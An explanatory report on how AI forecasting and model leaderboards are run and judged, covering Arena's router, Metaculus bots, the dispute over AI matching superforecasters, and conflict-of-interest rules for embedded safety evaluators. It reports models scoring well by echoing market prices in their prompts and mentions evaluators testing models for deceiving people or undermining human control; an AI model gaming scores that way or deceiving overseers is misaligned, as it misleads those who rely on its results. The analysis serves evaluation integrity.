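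Max may now affect other companies' scores too. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since 12 May votes in these battles have counted towards the leaderboard. Arena found that models had an advantage in these battles when their developer had also made the model that gave the earlier answers, and it now corrects for this. But a week before the votes began to count, Arena made Max the default for every kind of direct chat, so Max often decides which developer's model gives the earlier answers. If Arena also turns Max's sessions into battles, a router that favours one developer could give that developer a small advantage wherever the correction is incomplete. Arena does not explain in its changelog how the correction treats conversations routed by Max.

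### Metaculus and its 62 bots

Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI bots forecast real events. It counted 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, or 111 without its own, so Metaculus ran 62 of the 173, more than a third of the field.

The names of Metaculus' bots typically begin with "metac" and include the model and news service each bot uses, so other entrants can recognise them. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) offered $58,000 in prizes and allowed each user one prize-eligible bot. If Metaculus counts as one user, this rule alone would keep at least 61 of its bots from winning money.

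Metaculus's prize rules vary by contest. Bots can enter its most popular tournament for people but can't win prizes there, according to Metaculus (2026). They can win money in Market Pulse, a smaller contest with a $7,000 prize pool.

Metaculus's house bots are useful because they are simple. Each one gives its model recent news and combines five forecasts, so differences between the bots mostly come from the models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots built on GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Without that bot, it would have been hard to separate GPT-5's contribution from that of the makers' own software.

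Metaculus also has an organiser's advantages. Its staff write the questions. Entrants must be willing to share their code or describe how their bots work, and must complete a survey to be eligible for prizes, so Metaculus learns a great deal about its competitors' methods. It shares much of this by publishing what worked, and it offers newcomers a template bot to build on. Arena has shared the votes used to train Max less freely.

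The 62 bots could also affect other entrants' scores. Metaculus uses a "peer score", which measures how much better a forecast is than the other entrants' forecasts on the same question. If Metaculus added weak bots of its own to a question, everybody else's score on it would rise by about the same amount, so the ranking of bots that answer every question would hardly change. A bot that skipped the question would miss the increase. Metaculus could avoid this by leaving its own bots out of the comparison when it calculates the official ranking.

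OpenAI and Anthropic give entrants free use of their models. This separate tie to developers could influence which models people build on, but it doesn't give either company control over the outcomes of the questions.

### Forecasting companies that grade themselves

Companies that build forecasting systems often score their own systems by backtesting, which means running them on questions whose outcomes are already known. Lightning Rod tested its Foresight-32B model on Metaculus questions that it had kept out of training. The model had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model from Alibaba. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Mantic, another forecasting company, reported that extra training had raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus questions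 from the second quarter of 2025.

A company that backtests has most of an organiser's freedom. It can pick the rival, repeat the test and decide which result to publish. It also has to keep the outcome out of the model's training data and search results, and even an honest team can fail at this.

Lightning Rod and Mantic reduced the problem by using questions that Metaculus had written. Both have also competed in live contests run by others, where nobody knew the answers yet. Foresight-32B reached first place in the sports section of one, Prophet Arena. Mantic has ranked well in Metaculus tournaments, though possibly with a different system from the one it backtested. The live results deserve more weight than the backtests because the companies could not choose the questions or try again after seeing the outcomes.

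### When a house entry is worth having

An organiser often has good reasons to enter its own contest. It can run a simple baseline on every question, keep the same design from one season to the next, and publish how it works. Few outside entrants would do this, because a simple baseline is unlikely to win anything. If Metaculus banned its own entries, its readers would lose some of the most informative comparisons in its tournaments.

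This defence depends on the organiser not competing for the prize, whether money or publicity. Metaculus's baselines mostly meet this condition, because they are useful even when they lose. Max is a product Arena wants people to use, and Arena launched it by announcing that it was number one. Leaving Max off the leaderboard afterwards did not undo that publicity, and it removed the easiest way for readers to compare Max's score with those of newer models.

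Arena could list its router, Max, on the leaderboard without a rank, collect new blind votes for the version people use, and publish the score of every version it tries. Its newer AutoEvals ranking, judged by models trained on Arena votes, would be a poor substitute for those blind votes, because the judges and Max would have been trained on votes from the same people.

An outside test would be more convincing. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard set up at Rice University, compares routers on performance and cost, using questions from many fields at several levels of difficulty. Arena compared Max with single models, so its results can't show whether a customer would do better with somebody else's router.

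## Who decides whether AI has matched the best human forecasters?

No single body decides this. The organisers of each forecasting contest choose the questions, the human opponents and the scoring rule, and those choices largely determine the result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the non-profit behind ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this. The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus, where a team of the ten best bots has finished almost level with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. AI now seems very close to the best humans on short-term questions, but neither contest shows that it is ahead.

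### Why copying the market pays

ForecastBench grades yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

If the true chance of the event is p, a forecaster can expect this score on average:

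expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term reflects luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 0.70, and that is its true probability. A forecaster who copies the price has an expected score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, the same as the crowd that set it. Someone who researches the question independently and settles on 0.60 has an expected score of 0.22. The copier gets the better (lower) score without having contributed anything.

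To beat the crowd, a forecaster has to know when the market price is wrong, and knowing this improves the score only slightly. If the true chance of an event is 0.80 and the market price is 0.70, a forecaster who copies the market can expect a Brier score of 0.17, while one who spots the mistake and forecasts 0.80 can expect 0.16 (lower is better).

AI models used this shortcut early on. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, it ranked first on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

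Since March 2026 FRI has converted Brier scores into a Brier Index, on which 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Converting Brier scores to the index doesn't change anyone's rank, because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root. But *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the conversion moved the Forecasting Research Institute's projected date for AI parity from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on the other. The paper also said that the index, like the Brier score, rewards people for stating their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that this is wrong, because on a single question someone who believes the chance is 70% would do better on average by answering 100%. The institute published a correction.

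### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

FRI releases 500 questions every two weeks, half of them market questions and half database questions. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A typical database question is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average.

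The Baseline leaderboard ranks models without search tools or market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows almost any method, and its prompts include the market price. A third, preliminary leaderboard gives early results on database questions only.

Outside teams compete on the Tournament board under the rules in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2025). A team has 24 hours to download the questions and upload its forecasts, and may keep its code secret. FRI publishes the forecasts a day later and ranks the system after 50 days. Entrants include the AI developers xAI and Google DeepMind and the forecasting start-ups Cassi and Torchcast.

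The human scores are much older. FRI collected them in July 2024 from superforecasters who each forecast only once, on questions drawn from a set of 200. The models available then answered the same questions, and *ForecastBench* reported that the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. No superforecaster on the leaderboard has answered a question since. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that there were 39 superforecasters and that 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. Those 57 questions determine half of the humans' overall score.

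To compare human forecasters from 2024 with AI models from 2026, FRI has to adjust for the difficulty of the questions each group answered. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, because a question the market forecast badly was presumably hard.

Database questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the models that answered them. Suppose that in 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.10 and an older model scored 0.15. In 2026 the older model scores 0.18 on new questions, and a new model scores 0.13. The new questions look 0.03 harder, so FRI would credit the new model with 0.10, level with the humans. (These numbers are invented.)

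The adjustment works only if the older model still forecasts as well as it did in 2024. If outdated knowledge caused 0.02 of its decline, the questions were only 0.01 harder and the new model's adjusted score should be 0.12. FRI limits this problem by excluding models from its difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends. In FRI's simulations, the adjusted ranking correlated with the true order at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This is a considerable improvement, but it doesn't replace asking humans and machines the same questions.

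### The July 2026 claim

In early July, Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) responded with figures from its leaderboard. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) described systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

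FRI tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. All four values are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the assumption.

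But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. A small enough sample would make almost any two forecasters "indistinguishable". To demonstrate parity, FRI would have to say how small a gap counts as equal and then show that the true gap is smaller.

FRI also announced that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. In August, Cassi had an index of 76.6 on these questions and the superforecasters had 75.6, a lead of about 0.005 in Brier score. The error ranges Dominus calculated imply a margin of error of roughly 0.024 either way on that lead, so Cassi could be well ahead or well behind.

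On the preliminary board, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, but early leads there can fade. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the humans in March 2026 and that only one still did in April.

The number of entrants also affects the result. In an FRI survey whose median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, one respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance", according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The same effect makes the best of many private variants look better than it is on Arena.

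FRI acknowledged most of these problems in its announcement. It said that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the overlapping error ranges are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The word "likely" in the title is defensible if it refers only to ForecastBench's questions and those 2024 forecasts, but the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters in general is much broader.

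### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) came out about a week later. Its main objection is that FRI compares constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024.

The age of the forecasts is a problem partly because people now have better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of the field, cites a study of 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. Superforecasters might gain less, since they are already more accurate. Still, a superforecaster using the normal tools of 2026 would probably do better than one working without AI help in 2024.

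Good Judgment also objects to the working conditions. The superforecasters faced many questions under time pressure, mostly worked alone and had little chance to update their answers. About eight people answered each question, whereas a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16, who discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites earlier research in which teams consistently beat individuals. These conditions probably lowered the human score, but nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

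A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results objected that the institute had compared a single AI model with the median of a group of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because combining forecasts usually cancels some individual errors. The objection matters less for Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

The two organisations also disagree about the questions. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could just as well have come from a database. It adds that AI teams now know the templates for the database questions and can build systems to suit them, while the superforecasters had no such preparation.

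Both are partly right. Building a tool that checks the right database takes skill, and a customer who needs that kind of forecast will benefit. But that skill is poor evidence of how well the tool would forecast a sudden diplomatic crisis for which no database exists.

Good Judgment's last piece of evidence is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment says the AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and that the system's explanations referred to market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%.

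The superforecasters deserve credit for that call, but it gave them only a small advantage. They scored a perfect zero, while a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 and one of 88% would have scored 0.0144. The US central bank normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test probably covered no more than about 14. It also used past decisions, so it is harder to be sure that no later information reached the AI. The test is a reasonable illustration of an AI relying on the market, but it is too small to show who forecasts interest rates best.

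### The copier line

Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were forecasting or repackaging market prices. In August, Dominus tried to answer this with 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions.

FRI already subtracts the market's score on each market question, so a forecaster who just submits the market price scores zero. Dominus converted that zero to a value on the Brier Index and called it the copier line. The line can be calculated in two ways because ForecastBench uses two prices. The prompt gives a price that is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, while FRI judges difficulty by the price on the due date, which is more accurate.

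| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the older price. On their 57 settled questions, the superforecasters beat the due-date price, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100.

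Dominus's most quotable result is that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than "the price they were handed", and that none demonstrably beat it. But the calculation uses FRI's adjusted scores, which are measured against the price on the due date, and no entrant was handed that price. Fewer than 442 would have done significantly worse than the older price that entrants were given. The 527 also seem to include some of FRI's own test runs in which the models saw no price.

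The claim that no forecaster beat the market depends on a strict standard of proof. With so many tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, and applied it separately to forecasters above and below the market. A joint correction would probably have passed both Cassi and the superforecasters, because the procedure becomes more lenient when it finds hundreds of clear differences. Separate corrections suit the question better, but they show only that the evidence for any winner is limited. Before correction, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market in Dominus's tests.

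Dominus argues that those two uncorrected results are fair because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. This is true of the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but not of Cassi, which FRI named because it topped the leaderboard. Dominus then tested Cassi on largely the same results, so some of its lead is probably luck that would disappear on fresh questions.

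A separate experiment gives clearer evidence about copying, because FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. It would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so its adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. The price accounted for nearly all of these basic models' success on market questions.

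The leading entries may not work the same way. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, but about half of all market questions have prices below 5% or above 95%, and good forecasters will often agree on those without copying. The Tournament rules also let entrants look up live prices. Cassi and the superforecasters scored above both copier lines, so if their leads are real, they added something to the price. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their written reasoning.

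Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index on market questions had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. FRI adds the average difficulty of all settled market questions back into everyone's score, and that average had risen by 37%. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes percentage comparisons misleading. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average, the same forecasts would put the difference at about 33%.

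For the same reason, publishing the copier line wouldn't change who comes first. *Beyond Brier*, a 2026 preprint, points out that subtracting the market's score on a question affects every forecaster equally. The line would show readers how much of a score they could have got by copying the market.

FRI answered some of Dominus's questions about the method. It said that the due-date price is the right standard for Tournament systems because they have tools, and that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard. The first point is reasonable, since a system with web access can find the newer price. Dominus credits FRI with already disclosing the effects in the analysis, and objects mainly to how other people repeat FRI's results. Good Judgment's complaint that FRI's announcement did not discuss the copying was fair, since FRI's researchers had reported it nine months earlier.

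### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the biggest weakness of ForecastBench. Its Pro forecasters, chosen from the best on its platform, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, it also picked the ten bots for its bot team by their results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

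The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the Pro team gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.22 times as high as the bot team did. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pro team | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
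| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the last result on 1 December. The approximate range in the table is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. The summer result is slightly closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it doesn't show further improvement.

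The spring range is better evidence of near-parity than FRI's p-values because it limits how large the humans' lead could plausibly be. An average Pro lead of 20 points, as in mid-2025, is no longer plausible. Good Judgment's July 2026 statement that Metaculus's Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin" fits the contests up to mid-2025 but not the spring result.

The same spring data would support other headlines, depending on whom Metaculus compares and on what:

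- The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, well behind the team of ten.
- On 63 yes-or-no questions the bot team scored −2.5, and on nine multiple-choice questions it scored −5.0.
- On 21 numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, the bot team was ahead by 3.5.
- The Pro team did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.
- Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

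Metaculus warns that the samples for each question type are small. The individual rankings are also noisy, though they moved in the same direction as the team scores. In the summer, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so it can't detect a difference like the one between the bots' numeric and multiple-choice results.

The choice of human opponents can have an even larger effect. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But when Metaculus counted only the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place was in the bottom half.

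More elaborate bots do better in the Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest, Cassi was fourth, Mantic was fifth, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so luck strongly affects who leads. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans and now considers it close.

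### What each side stands to gain

Good Judgment has the most obvious financial interest, which it discloses at the end of its longer posts about ForecastBench. It could lose government and corporate clients if people widely believed that AI had matched the best human forecasters, since AI forecasts are far cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

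Good Judgment's commercial interest doesn't weaken the objections that anyone can check, such as the age of the human forecasts. It matters more for the company's statement that AI hasn't equalled its superforecasters in client work, because outsiders can't examine the sample, which the company admits is small. Good Judgment has also proposed a new contest with continuous updating and questions from real decision-makers, conditions that resemble both a client's needs and the service the company sells.

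FRI doesn't sell either the human or the AI forecasts on ForecastBench. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, covers three years of maintaining the benchmark. Open Philanthropy also funds work on the risks of AI, which gives it a reason to want AI progress measured but no obvious reason to favor either side.

FRI benefits from attention. "AI matches superforecasters" is a better headline than "humans still slightly ahead", and Good Judgment called FRI's post on X "clickbait". FRI also needs strong teams to keep entering, and it offers to feature the successful ones on its blog. These are ordinary incentives for a research group. FRI also published its data and listed its caveats, which counts against the idea that it was hiding a weak result.

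FRI's personal ties would more naturally bias it in the other direction, against announcing that AI has matched the best human forecasters. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, helped found both FRI and Good Judgment and co-wrote the original ForecastBench paper. His reputation rests partly on the skill of human forecasters. This is a reason for disclosure, but nothing suggests that it affected the scores.

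The companies that enter have an interest in doing well and publicizing it. Lightning Rod, for instance, promoted the July results in a blog post titled *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. De Neufville discloses that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup.

ForecastBench also lets teams enter anonymously and submit more than one system, so a company could wait for the scores and put its name on only its best entry. This is less of a problem than private testing on Arena, because the anonymous entries' forecasts and scores are public, although readers can't see who made them.

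People who repeat the results also have a good deal of influence. In November Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Epoch AI, which republishes ForecastBench scores, describes the comparison with humans as direct and doesn't mention that the human forecasts were made in 2024.

FRI promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December. It will have to decide how many people answer each question, whether they may work together or use AI, and whether they see the market price. Good Judgment has already said that a repeat of the 2024 design would "merely reset the clock".

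## Do conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators catch the conflicts?

The rules catch the most obvious conflicts but miss several others. AEF-1, a standard that several outside testers of AI models have adopted, rules out control by the developer under test. Its checklist also includes a question about staff who work for that developer or a direct competitor, but the question covers only current jobs. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators had been discussing a job at Anthropic, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Outsiders know about the talks because METR disclosed them anyway.

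### Outsiders inside the company

METR, Transluce and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human control. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer and see much of what its employees see. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can look at this material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the company Goodfire.

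Embedded evaluation requires a lot of trust in the evaluators. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but readers of an embedded evaluator's report usually can't see the evidence behind it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations whose industry ties Joe Bak-Coleman criticised, has published two sets of rules. One of them, AEF-1, came out in December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in general. Some of the organisations that report under it also helped to create it. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR lists AEF-1 among the standards it contributed to.

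Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the clauses that matter most for conflicts of interest. An evaluator has to be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A narrower item in the checklist concerns evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Another requires disclosure of any stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator.

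Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, so a reader depends on their honesty and on the Forum having asked the right questions. METR included a checklist in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

The AI Evaluator Forum's second set of rules, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter signed by more than 100 people. It is stricter than the AEF-1 clauses on control. Under it, AI developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Arena could not meet these conditions as an embedded evaluator at a developer that buys its evaluations. The chief executive of Artificial Analysis, which also ranks models, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

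The letter also calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' data. It says evaluators should be free to publish their findings and evidence. Developers could remove material only temporarily and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The letter also says evaluators should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report.

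### What evaluators may see and publish

Three recent agreements differ considerably in how much access they gave and how much control the developer kept over the report.

| | METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal risk report | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts for six weeks |
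| Developer's power over the report | Could veto it or remove any part | Could remove non-public information | Can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the developer removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Not yet known |

The October agreement gave Anthropic more power, but Anthropic did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. By November METR had better terms and much more access, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), probably because METR had seen far more that was worth keeping secret.

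Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

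Transluce's terms fall short of the Forum's letter in at least two ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also seems broader than the redactions the letter allows. Transluce, which chairs the Forum, therefore accepted less than what the Forum had called a minimum two months earlier. Transluce was open about this and described the pilot as a first step. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

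In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of OpenAI's four choices but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

OpenAI must also approve Transluce's embedded staff, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest. This screening can help catch some conflicts, such as an evaluator's ties to a competitor. It is less likely to stop someone who hopes to work at OpenAI, because OpenAI has little reason to object to that.

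### Discussing a job while assessing the employer

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

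METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main statistical estimate, based on an index that combines benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An evaluator who preferred a higher or lower figure could therefore have argued for one without falsifying anything, so it matters who makes such judgements.

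Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, where METR also answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, because job talks do not count as employment.

Bak-Coleman is right that the question is too narrow. But AEF-1's general clause requires disclosure of "potential conflicts of interest", which on any ordinary reading include job talks. METR disclosed them, as the clause requires. A less careful evaluator, though, could answer each specific question truthfully and assume there was nothing else to report.

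METR's own policy is harder to satisfy by completing a checklist. According to the passage Bak-Coleman quotes, METR's staff have to write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. This test covers ties that aren't on any checklist, and it takes into account whether someone checked the spelling or chose the statistical method. Its main weakness is that staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and they may be too generous to colleagues they trust.

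Most people would probably trust an assessment somewhat less if they learned that one of its evaluators had been in job talks with the company. How much less should depend on when the talks began and what the evaluator did. On a team this small, one person working full-time throughout would have done about 40% of the work.

METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses any that remain. The safest way to reduce this conflict would have been to keep the person away from the conclusions or to postpone the talks until METR had published.

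It is hard to say which way the job talks would have pushed the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Investors might have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. But Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, so the finding was also awkward for the company.

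In its other report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence against serious favouritism, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking it properly.

### A competitor's money at Goodfire

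Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors, so a company Anthropic had invested in was going to examine Anthropic's closest competitor.

Goodfire had announced Anthropic's investment itself, so the tie was public long before OpenAI chose Goodfire. Bak-Coleman says the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still owns the shares. If it does, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake in any report it makes under AEF-1.

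But AEF-1 would require only disclosure. Its clause on control applies only to the developer under test, which here is OpenAI, so in principle Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking it. This looks like an oversight. The Forum's later letter partly corrects it by saying that AI developers, which would seem to include competitors, should not own or govern embedded evaluators. The letter doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership, so a small investment like the one in Goodfire might still be acceptable.

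An evaluator's tie to a developer's competitor usually creates a different risk from a tie to the developer. Goodfire may have a reason to be too hard on OpenAI, because a damaging report would benefit Goodfire's shareholder. OpenAI can partly protect itself, since it chose Goodfire and presumably knew about the investment. The public can't tell whether a harsh report would be fair, or whether Goodfire had gone easy on OpenAI to avoid seeming biased.

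Two American heart associations have a sensible rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with a tie to any company whose product competes with one under consideration may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. OpenAI could do something similar by letting Goodfire contribute technical work while another assessor wrote the conclusions about how OpenAI compares with its competitors. If the assessments make no such comparisons, the conflict is less serious.

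### Former employees and look-back rules

Bak-Coleman also found two cases in which people helped to assess a company that had previously paid them, though neither involved simultaneous employment. The following table compares these cases with METR's job talks and Goodfire.

| Who | Tie | Where it was public | Covered by AEF-1's specific items on jobs or competitors' stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A METR evaluator | Discussed a job at Anthropic while assessing it | METR's report | No |
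| Goodfire | Took investment from Anthropic before agreeing to assess OpenAI | Goodfire's funding announcement | Yes, if Anthropic still has the stake |
| Luke Hewitt | Advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, then co-wrote a Transluce report that tested OpenAI's GPT-4o | Hewitt's website; OpenAI also credits him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o | No |
| Tom Cunningham | Left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI | Cunningham's website | No |

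None of these people hid their ties, but a reader of the Transluce or METR report might have to search the authors' personal websites to find them. Bak-Coleman notes that Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist for METR's report.

Scientific journals deal with this by requiring authors to declare ties that ended within a set number of years, known as a look-back period. *PNAS* uses 48 months before submission. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' disclosure form, which many medical journals share, has used 36 months for most kinds of tie. Cunningham had left OpenAI by September 2025, and METR's report came out the following May, so either rule would have covered him. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Hewitt's work on it would also fall well inside the 48-month period.

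These rules require authors to disclose their ties but don't stop former employees from publishing. AEF-1 could likewise add a look-back period without the Forum's members losing any staff, so its omission is hard to defend. A look-back period would also reveal possible bias for or against a company, because a former employee may be loyal to an old employer or have left on bad terms.

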